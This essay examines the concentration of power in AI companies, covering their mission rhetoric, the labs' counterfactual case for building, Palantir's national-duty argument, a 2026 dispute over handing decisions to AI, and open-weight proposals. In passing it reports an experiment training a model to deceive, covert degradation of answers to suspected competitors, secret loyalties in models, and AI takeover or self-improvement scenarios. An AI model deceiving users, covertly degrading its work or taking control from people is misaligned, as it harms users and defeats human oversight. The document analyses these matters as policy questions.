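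Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, calls the companies' justification "simply a cover" for gathering more power and funding. The reporter who quoted her, in an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, wrote that the companies cast themselves in a "quasi-civilizational crusade". In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Khlaaf says companies use the race to avoid safety and security checks on military AI. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* makes a similar charge about the wider economy, and blames government contracts and weak enforcement of competition law for making AI seem "too strategic to fail".

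AI Now has good evidence that the industry used this argument, but it is hard to say how often the argument decided the outcome, because bills fail in Congress for many reasons. Some evidence suggests that the argument doesn't always protect companies. The same rivalry led the US government to restrict exports of advanced chips, and Nvidia and Oracle lost a large market as a result. Federal judges also ruled against Google on search in 2024 and on advertising technology in 2025, despite talk of a race. Those judges were applying an old law, so the argument may work better against new laws than against existing ones.

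Most of this evidence also concerns a race between nations, which is different from a mission to benefit humanity. Palantir's manifesto openly sides with the West, but OpenAI's Charter does not mention China. Hao answers that Altman joined the two ideas in a 2024 newspaper article about whether democratic or authoritarian AI would shape the future. The critics' case is therefore stronger against companies that make this connection than against a mission statement on its own.

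### Why good intentions do not answer the charge

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's life at will, whether or not they use it. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still lives at his mercy and has every reason to keep him happy. On this account, company leaders could not answer the objection to their power by saying that they mean well, though many of them probably do. The AI Now Institute similarly recommends a "zero trust" policy towards AI companies, under which the law would not rely on their benevolence.

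Pettit objects to power that the people subject to it do not control. A tax office interferes with almost everybody, but it does not dominate them if they control it through elections, laws and courts. The complaint against AI companies therefore depends on the people affected lacking such control, and would weaken if they gained it.

The complaint also applies more strongly to people who cannot avoid the software, such as job applicants whose applications an employer uses it to reject, than to chatbot users, who can close the chatbot if they dislike it. AI Now says that AI is mostly used on people, not by them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) examines such cases, including university admissions and pretrial detention. It defines power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests, and it holds that companies that design these systems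 exercise power alongside the organisations that use them. It treats legitimacy as a relationship between decision-makers and the people they make decisions about. An employer's contract with an AI company therefore cannot make the company's power over an applicant legitimate, because the applicant never agreed to it.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) examines computer systems that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. He asks what this power is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. A good purpose answers only the first of these questions. The second concerns procedure, such as whether the rules are consistent and whether people can challenge a decision. The third concerns authority, because even a sensible rule, fairly applied, may come from someone who had no right to impose it.

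Suppose a company decides its chatbot will refuse to discuss a disputed medical treatment. Even if the refusal protects patients and applies equally to everyone, it is fair to ask why the company should settle the matter for a whole country. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, credits Lazar with the insight that such design choices are a form of governing, which makes them subject to the standards people apply to governments. A mission to benefit humanity gives the choice a purpose but doesn't explain why the company has the authority to make it.

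Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those with power over them hold it legitimately. Private assurances from a company would not meet this standard even if they were true.

Lazar's standards seem to matter more as people have fewer alternatives. This answers the objection that newspaper editors also decide what people will read, yet hardly anyone thinks they need a public mandate. Readers who dislike one newspaper can buy another, and no editor controls what all the others print. The philosophical complaint therefore still depends partly on how many companies control AI.

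### Chartered companies and railways

The East India Company is perhaps the clearest historical case of a company that became an empire. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It later raised its own army, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It answered to shareholders in London but came to rule millions of people who had no say in its decisions.

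It took Parliament more than 80 years to remove the East India Company's power. When the company needed a government loan in 1773, Parliament imposed new rules on it, and in 1784 it set up a board of ministers to supervise the company's political affairs. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory. Parliament had considerable leverage throughout, because the company needed money and had to renew its charter about every 20 years.

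Unlike the East India Company, AI companies have no armies or tax collectors, and a foreign government can ban their products. They also don't depend on a special charter, so legislatures have no regular occasion to renegotiate their powers. The comparison is closer for people abroad. An Indian or Kenyan user of an American chatbot has no vote in the country with the most control over its maker. When the East India Company's rule ended, power passed to the British government and not to Indians, so "regaining control" of a company may not give power to the people it affects.

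The East India Company's history fits Hao's argument about the civilising mission less well. The company was wary of missionaries because it thought they might provoke unrest and harm trade. In 1813 Parliament made it admit them and set aside money for education, but by then it already governed much of India. Its power had grown without much help from a civilising mission, although later British governments used that language freely to defend their rule.

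American railways are a better comparison for economic dependence. Farmers needed them to sell their crops (DAME Magazine, 2026), and state governments paid for many of them in the hope of development. Some of the money was wasted or stolen. The two men who ran the Western North Carolina Railroad took $3 million from the state and invested it in Florida railways. In Nebraska, the Union Pacific built a nine-mile loop to claim another $144,000. In an interview published by the journalist Derek Thompson, the railway companies are also credited with inventing modern political lobbying.

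The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, citing Wall Street Journal figures, puts planned AI spending in 2026 by Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet at $670 billion, or 2.1% of US output, compared with about 2% for railway building in the 1850s. In an article for Fortune, the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed counts more companies and expects spending of between $800 billion and $1 trillion a year, all of it in very few hands. He thinks the railway boom is a warning because it ended in the crash of 1873.

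A crash would not necessarily spread power. After the panic of 1893, J. P. Morgan and other bankers reorganised bankrupt railways into larger systems. AI Now, which called the AI boom a bubble in 2025, expects the big cloud companies to come out ahead even if the boom disappoints, because they will still own the data centres. It also describes the companies' power as inflated and open to disruption, which is hard to reconcile with its confidence that the largest of them will come out ahead either way.

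Governments eventually got control of railway prices. Several Midwestern states set maximum charges in the early 1870s, and in 1877 the Supreme Court accepted that a state could regulate private businesses on which the public depended. In 1886 the court stopped states from regulating traffic that crossed their borders, so Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission the following year. Judges repeatedly weakened the commission until Congress gave it the power to set maximum rates in 1906. The process took more than 30 years and succeeded partly because angry farmers could vote.

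A model's behaviour is harder for a regulator to inspect than a railway's price list, though, and an AI company can move some of its business to another country, which a railway couldn't do with its track. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI has threatened to relocate if the US government doesn't give it enough support. But most AI customers can choose between several models, while many towns had only one railway.

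Companies have long acted first and waited for the law to approve what they had done, but Veitch argues that autonomous AI cannot be made lawful afterwards in the same way. Law works by holding persons responsible, and an AI system is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues almost the opposite, that describing AI systems as independent actors draws attention away from the organisations that build and use them, which are the proper targets of legal claims. Rehak's view makes more sense for the companies discussed here, because a court can order the owner to pay without punishing the model. Veitch's case is stronger for AI agents on decentralised networks, which may have no owner a court can find.

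### Public standards, rival suppliers and older warnings

Defenders of the companies can point out that claiming a mission exposes a company to criticism an ordinary business would escape. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Sharma and Monalisa ask why companies that believe AI could have civilisational consequences still make most of the decisions about how fast to proceed. That question would have much less force against a company that had promised only to make money.

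Hao's explanation of OpenAI's mission supports this reply, though she may not have intended it to. If OpenAI needed an inspiring purpose to recruit scarce researchers, those researchers can leave when they think it has abandoned that purpose, and the company has a reason to avoid losing them. But having a standard to judge a company by does not give employees the power to enforce it. Coxon could resign and speak publicly, but he could not make either company slow down. Sharma and Monalisa also object that the public shouldn't have to rely on employees to find out what is going wrong.

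Customers can also leave, and AI Now acknowledges that models are becoming cheaper and more alike. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest, reportedly at a fraction of the compute cost. Nvidia's share price fell by almost 17%, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. AI Now's explanation is that cheap models help companies that already own the data centres and the products through which people use AI. A business can switch models fairly easily, but moving its records to a new cloud provider or retraining its staff on different office software is much harder. The freedom to leave therefore limits the power of companies that only make models more than it limits the power of Microsoft, Google or Amazon. It does not help people who are affected by AI without being customers, such as job applicants.

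Some warnings about AI are much older than the companies now accused of profiting from them, and came from people who had no AI company to protect. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose people gave it instead of the one they really wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and added that people would need a way to keep it under control.

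Their record makes it implausible that the industry invented these dangers to avoid regulation. It doesn't show how companies use the warnings now, since an honest warning can still be convenient for the company that repeats it. The company's next request is better evidence of that use. Khlaaf's word "cover" describes a warning followed by a request for subsidies much better than one followed by a request for binding rules.

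## The companies' case for leading AI development themselves

Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders accept much of what their critics say about the dangers of AI, but they keep building it. Their main justification is a counterfactual argument. They expect somebody to build very powerful AI soon even if their companies hold back, so they think careful developers in democracies should lead.

Anthropic's founders said they left OpenAI in 2021 because they wanted a company that put safety first. A research project described in Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* shows why they thought they needed advanced models for this. A team under Evan Hubinger planned to train a version of Claude to deceive its users and test whether standard training methods would remove the deception, an experiment that requires a model capable of deceiving people.

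Amodei makes the argument most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. He describes AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He calls the idea of stopping its development, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company refused to build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on.

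Amodei also thinks that being first could matter enormously, because each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader might become very hard to catch. He therefore wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. That would give democracies a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully.

OpenAI puts more weight on gradual release. Altman argues that society has to encounter each level of AI capability, understand it and adapt to it before the next one arrives. OpenAI can only manage that process if it has frontier models to release.

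Written out as premises, the shared argument looks like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does.
2. It matters a great deal who is at the front when that happens.
3. A careful developer at the front can make the outcome safer through its research, its example or its influence on the law.
4. The company making the argument is more careful than the developers who would lead in its absence.
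5. The company's participation does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

Company leaders argue mostly for the first two premises, but these don't justify much by themselves. Even if a company can't prevent powerful AI by staying out, it still needs a reason to help build it. That reason has to come from the last three premises, which are claims about the company itself.

The first premise also makes the third harder to defend. If rivals are nearly as fast, a careful company never gains much of a lead that it could use to be more cautious, and has to do good mainly through its example and its lobbying. Amodei's best reasons support keeping the United States ahead of China, but not keeping Anthropic ahead of Google. He would leave competition between companies in democracies to industry standards and regulation.

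Some evidence supports the third premise. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers that could help somebody make a biological weapon. In some models they account for close to 5% of running costs. Amodei says some other companies have adopted classifiers too, though he doesn't claim they were copying Anthropic. He also worries that companies will drop them to save money, since no company is required to keep them.

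The fourth premise is only a comparison, and a company can be more careful than its rivals without being careful enough. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), one insider said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to make such a system reliably do what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, said that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more worried.

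### What Amodei and Altman concede

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, in order of severity. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies are fourth, which he admits is "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one.

Amodei's reasons resemble those of the companies' critics. AI companies control large data centres, train the best models, know the most about using them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so many of the steps towards building an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. But he thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash" its users, and he wants the public to watch for this.

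Putting states first is reasonable because they have armies and police. But the order also suits a company that sells AI to the American government, and it treats governments and companies as separate dangers even though a government may rely on a company's models.

Amodei also worries about concentrated wealth. At its height, John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of US output, which would now be about $600 billion. Amodei put Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion, before AI had produced most of its economic effects. He can imagine AI and chip companies together taking in about $3 trillion a year and making some people trillionaires. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he fears that people would lose political influence once nobody needed their work. He favours progressive taxation, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies, and says those who lead the boom should be willing to give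 away "both their wealth and their power".

In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had happened "almost by accident". This is hard to reconcile with his remark, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, about Anthropic becoming "the pre-eminent company" so that it can "pull the ecosystem along with us". Anthropic may have grown so fast by chance, but its founders intended it to be at the front of the field.

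Altman has made similar concessions. In April 2026 he promised that OpenAI would resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He also wrote that no laboratory could ensure a good future alone and that his company deserved "an enormous amount of scrutiny". In June OpenAI said that concentrated power "creates fragility". In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI without anyone else having a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

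But Altman's April statement leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. He calls for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, but he also says OpenAI may at times have to trade some user "empowerment" for more "resilience", and he names nobody outside the company who would have to agree.

Admissions like these have some value as evidence because they run against the speakers' commercial interests, but they do little to limit the companies' power unless somebody else can act on them. Amodei went beyond admitting the problem in June 2026, when he called for mandatory tests and audits of frontier models, with a government power to block or reverse a release if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, as Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported.

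### Rivals, speed and the choice of a judge

Any developer can use the counterfactual argument. If every company sincerely believes that it is the most careful, all of them will build, though at most one can be right. A Chinese laboratory could likewise argue that leaving the lead to Americans would be reckless. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, making a similar complaint in a debate. He accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried, but said that their building AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

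Anthropic could correctly answer that the same argument may be sound from one company and unsound from another. Albergotti, who has spent years assessing what companies say about themselves, thinks Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". But outsiders need evidence about how each company behaves, because they can't tell from the argument which one is right about itself.

The industry's history is evidence against the fifth premise. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with both. Each group distrusted the companies already in the field and added another competitor. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's work on its next models. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s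 Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as "an external force of nature" even though leaders like him choose to race.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing down AI's ability to improve itself would be good, but that if this let "the least cautious actors" catch up, everyone might be less safe. A columnist in Mint calls such reasoning circular and unfalsifiable, and asks why an explosion of machine intelligence would be any safer if it began at Anthropic.

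The columnist is right that the central comparison is impossible, because nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic was never founded. But outsiders can check a prediction that follows from the argument. If a company wants the lead for the sake of caution, it should sometimes sacrifice some of that lead to be cautious, by delaying a model or giving up a market while its rivals carry on.

The industry's confidence that nobody can slow AI down has also weakened. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026, AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes. In January,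 Amodei had seen a path only to "a slight moderation" of the pace, but in September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that being able to slow progress deliberately would give safety research time to catch up.

If companies and governments could slow AI down together, the first premise describes their failure to agree more than a fact about the technology. A company might still be right that slowing down alone would give the lead to somebody worse. In that case, its argument is at least as good a reason to press for common limits as to build the next model.

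The counterfactual argument also doesn't establish who should decide which developers are careful. In practice each company judges itself, and as Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, "good intentions are not a governance system". Governments haven't settled the question either. Axios observed in June that the United States now had the power and the will to stop a frontier model from spreading, but no clear answer on who should make that decision or what evidence should trigger it.

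In September, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he feared that a single government could abuse it just as easily as a single company could. He preferred some kind of oversight or joint governance by several democratically elected governments, though he was not sure about "handing over" the technology, and he expected the process to take years. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* points out that this timetable doesn't match his forecast that powerful AI could exist as soon as next year. By his own estimates, the companies could build powerful AI before anyone was in a position to oversee it.

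Obsolete's deeper objection is that a democratic process would begin with whether to build such AI at all, and nobody has voted on that. Few inventions have had to pass such a vote, and legislatures can still restrict AI, though so far they have mostly let development go ahead. That reply would be adequate for most products, but it is weaker here because some of the builders think their product might kill everyone. Hubinger, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to Mint. Investors and customers have arguably accepted that risk, but most of the people exposed to it are neither.

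### Palantir's duty to the nation

Palantir thinks the elected government should decide, and that companies have a duty to arm it. In April 2026 the company published a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska.

Karp and Zamiska think engineers who owe their success and security to the United States have an obligation to help defend it. American military money paid for much of the early research behind computing, and the armed forces were among the first large customers for microchips. Karp and Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley later turned to advertising and consumer apps, and that some of its engineers became reluctant to work for the armed forces at all. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google's employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage.

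Palantir also argues that America's adversaries will build AI weapons whether or not Americans feel comfortable doing so, and that the only question is who builds them and for what purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise start from the claim that others will build the technology anyway, but they then have to show that they are more careful than their competitors, while Palantir has to persuade people that the American government deserves such weapons more than its enemies do.

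Even a large debt to a country may not create a duty to help defend it, since someone could repay it through taxes or by working on the country's hospitals. A duty to the nation is also different from a duty to whichever government is in office. Palantir sells the kind of software that it says patriotic companies should build. That doesn't make its principles wrong, but the company gives up little by holding them.

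Critics mainly fear that Palantir's programme would fuse state and corporate power. According to The Express Tribune (2026), Karp wants technology companies to play a greater role in governance as well as defence. The newspaper warns that the convergence of technology, defence and public policy is creating "a new class of corporate power", and questions whether the companies involved can remain merely commercial.

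Government and business normally restrain each other to some extent. A regulator can fine a company, and a company can challenge an unlawful order in court. Each has less reason to restrain the other when the state can't operate without the company's software and the company regards the state's enemies as its own. Military secrecy makes it hard for voters or journalists to see what the two do together.

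Amodei shares some of this fear, although Anthropic also supplies intelligence and defence agencies. Like Forethought, he thinks AI could let a democratic government turn its army and spies on its own citizens, because so few people would have to cooperate. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and he suggests legislators or courts may need to help oversee autonomous weapons. He also thinks that data centre spending already ties large technology companies' finances to politicians' interests, and that this makes the companies reluctant to criticise the government.

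Palantir's best reply is that refusing to work for the government is also an exercise of private power. If a few hundred unelected engineers can prevent an elected government from obtaining a lawful weapon, they have overruled the public on a question of national defence. Karp and Zamiska argue that a country can debate whether to go to war and still give its soldiers the best equipment, and that this applies to software as much as to rifles.

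This serious argument exposes a weakness in any mission to benefit humanity that lets a company choose which governments deserve its help. It is strongest when a legislature and courts can see what the software does and stop its use. Where they can't, obeying the government may only mean obeying the few officials who sign the contracts. The argument also fits Palantir's defence work better than its political ambitions. The 22 points extend to matters such as compulsory national service, and a contractor that campaigns over what citizens owe the state is doing more than supplying what the government ordered.

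### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In the autumn of 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should keep making the most important decisions. Altman had already told Senra in August that people should "deeply control the future". TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* said his remarks were believed to refer to Amodei.

In November Altman said it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer a cure for cancer if people would "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" in return. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected the idea of a gradual handover to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman said companies would have to guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers of control, and against the competitive pressures that might lead to them. He thought it would be "very bad"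 if they treated the next four years like the last four. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

Three days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that these executives were responding to a view common inside Anthropic. Her sources, whom she described only as people familiar with internal discussions, said a consensus had formed "among some employees" that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should, provided this was done safely. According to Mills, these employees reasoned that once AI was demonstrably better than any person at curing disease or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical. They compared this with self-driving cars,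 which people ought to prefer once the statistics show they are safer.

Mills also cited an old company slide, made public during litigation, that mentioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The spokesperson's response did not cover what employees believe.

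Mills's report is hard to weigh because she doesn't say how many people she spoke to or how many employees hold the view. A consensus among "some" of them could mean a dozen people or a thousand. The slide is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Obsolete attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and gives a longer version of the wording, where the phrase appears in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years. The phrase could be a sincere hope or a joke to start a discussion.

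Amodei answered on the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimate government or the right to decide for themselves in order to be safer or more efficient. He thought the same argument ruled out government by AI.

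Amodei distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought such automation would save many lives, but that society might want to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and that people might prefer to keep doing some things themselves even if AI did them better. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control while selling much the same products. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him.

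Axios stood by its account. A longer version of its follow-up, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), cites people familiar with company discussions who said the belief that AI will take over human decision-making was common. Both accounts could be accurate, because Amodei was describing his own opinion and Axios's sources were describing those of his colleagues.

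His distinction explains most of the earlier remarks that Mills quoted against him. When he told the New York Times in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", he could have been talking about tasks. Mills also cited his view that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, and he pointed out that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its existing models for that purpose.

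A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is more difficult for him. It describes, as a possibility and not a plan, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. Amodei's post cites the essay for its section on democracy but doesn't mention this passage.

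The passage also shows how easily the two categories overlap, a difficulty that Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, sees across the industry. A program that decides which disability claims to pay performs a task and also governs the claimants. By automating thousands of such tasks for sensible reasons, a society could hand over much of its government without deciding to.

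Anthropic's rivals have their own reasons to make the company look extreme, as Mills's report partly shows. She wrote that some AI leaders were privately frustrated because talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash against AI. People outside Anthropic also hold the belief. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expected a handover welcomed it.

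Amodei wrote that there should be no single decision-maker on automation, and that society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each decide some of the questions. For now, the companies decide how much of their own research to give to AI. Anthropic said in early November that it did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Yet in its filing for the share sale, the company credited Claude with more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September and said that each new model speeds up work on the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that Amodei did not say where the line should be drawn.

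## Two proposed remedies: spreading AI widely and placing it under public control

If the companies should not make these decisions alone, others need the means to make or resist them. One proposal is to spread AI so widely that no group gains a decisive advantage. Another is to put the companies, or at least their most dangerous models, under public control. These proposals partly conflict, because a government cannot supervise a model that thousands of people have already copied.

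### The case for spreading AI

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an opinion article of 28 July 2026 that the question was not whether superintelligence would exist but who would have access to it (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He gave his full answer two weeks later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even with a bad case. If everybody had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are now, when some people can afford much better representation than others.

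He applies the same reasoning to business and computer security and concludes that safety depends on a balance of power. People want different things, so he doesn't believe any single system could be benevolent towards all of them. He would rather have many agents, each working for a different person or business and keeping the others in check.

The lawyer example is persuasive partly because a trial has a judge and rules that both sides must follow. It also assumes that the lawyers are equally good, which Zuckerberg's plan might not achieve. Meta would offer free versions of its AI and auction extra compute. A richer litigant could therefore buy an AI lawyer that thinks for longer, which is a milder version of the problem Zuckerberg wants to solve.

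The companies that signed the July letter on open-weight models make a more commercial case. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they argue that organisations that can run a model on their own machines won't be locked into one supplier, and that competition will stop the gains from AI collecting in a few hands. They also think it is risky to rely on a small number of closed models, because outsiders may not be able to detect their faults. They ask the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation, the use of one model's outputs to help train another, which lets smaller developers learn from the leaders.

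Andy Konwinski is concerned more with researchers than with customers. He compares AI with the early internet, which large telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to close. It stayed open because individuals such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could use without permission. Konwinski thinks AI is becoming less open because scientists increasingly have to join a private company to work at the frontier.

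Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to make its product's answers worse, without telling the user, when that user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. He thinks the real problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. He concedes that it wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so it could hardly build models powerful enough to prevent one of them from gaining a decisive advantage. It could still train experts who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that make them. They could help with audits, since auditors may otherwise fall too far behind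 the companies to recognise a secret loyalty in a model. But the commons would depend partly on the companies' cooperation, since they own the models its members would need to study.

### Access and control

Wide access to AI can still leave people dependent on the company that provides it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever its developer does next, but someone who uses a free agent on a company's servers needs that company for every answer. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes this objection to Meta's plan, pointing out that a person with a free agent may still depend on Meta for the model, the compute and the rules.

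Meta offers both kinds of access. On the day Zuckerberg published his essay, the company announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. It also said it would give developers access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune (2026) reported. People therefore get more independence with the weaker model.

Zuckerberg also says that spreading models might not be enough if an AI system could improve itself. Such a system, he writes, might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outmatch everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. To prevent this, he wants Meta, other frontier companies and cloud providers to build enough compute to keep up, and to commit most of it to goals that ordinary people choose.

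That is a large concession, because the balance of power would then depend on a few companies keeping a promise about how they use their data centres, although he began by warning against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. Digital Trends notes that Meta alone expects to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and users have no vote on how Meta uses that infrastructure. An open-weight model gives users some protection against a company that refuses to serve them, but very little against one with a thousand times their compute.

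### What the supporters stand to gain

Most of the people and companies calling for openness would benefit from it. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, no matter who develops the models. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out compute, and Dell sells servers. Perplexity and Replit build products on top of AI models, so competition among model developers lowers their costs. Palantir gains from having more models to choose from. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that couldn't afford to train a frontier model.

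The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a ban would have hurt American companies that build on them. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from limiting open models on safety grounds.

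Google and OpenAI signed a few days later, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed.

Meta makes its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. PPC Land, a trade publication, found no mention of advertising in Zuckerberg's essay. A company with that income can afford to give models away, and doing so weakens rivals that depend on selling them. Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for openness has also varied. In July 2025 he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In his 2026 essay, he promises only to resume releasing "some" open models.

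Konwinski co-founded two of the companies that signed the letter, Databricks and Perplexity, but doesn't mention them in his essay. His commons would mainly serve academic researchers, though he also wants people to remain able to turn discoveries into start-ups.

Anthropic, which did not sign, has the opposite interest. Before Google and OpenAI joined, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that companies selling closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Amodei wants limits on distillation, which would protect Anthropic's revenue as well as slow China down, but he did not call for a blanket ban on open-weight models. Because both sides have money at stake, it makes more sense to judge their arguments than their motives.

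### Attackers and defenders

The main objection to spreading AI is that criminals and hostile states would get the same capabilities as everyone else. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone could download and modify, reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios. Any lag between open and closed models only delays the problem. The signatories of the July letter admit that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

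They reply that defenders gain too. A security team needs a model about as capable as the attacker's to find the same weaknesses first. Zuckerberg adds that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws. He also says that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a recent security incident. He expects police forces and armies to have more compute than criminals, and sometimes better models.

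If defenders are safe because they have better models and more compute, their safety doesn't come from equal access. Society would still have to decide who counts as a defender and who gets the better models.

The reply is strongest for computer security over the long run. Once a defender finds a flaw, the software's maker can send the same fix to every user. But a hospital or water company may take months to install it, and an attacker needs to find only one organisation that hasn't. A sudden release of a much more capable model could therefore help attackers first, even if it eventually made software safer.

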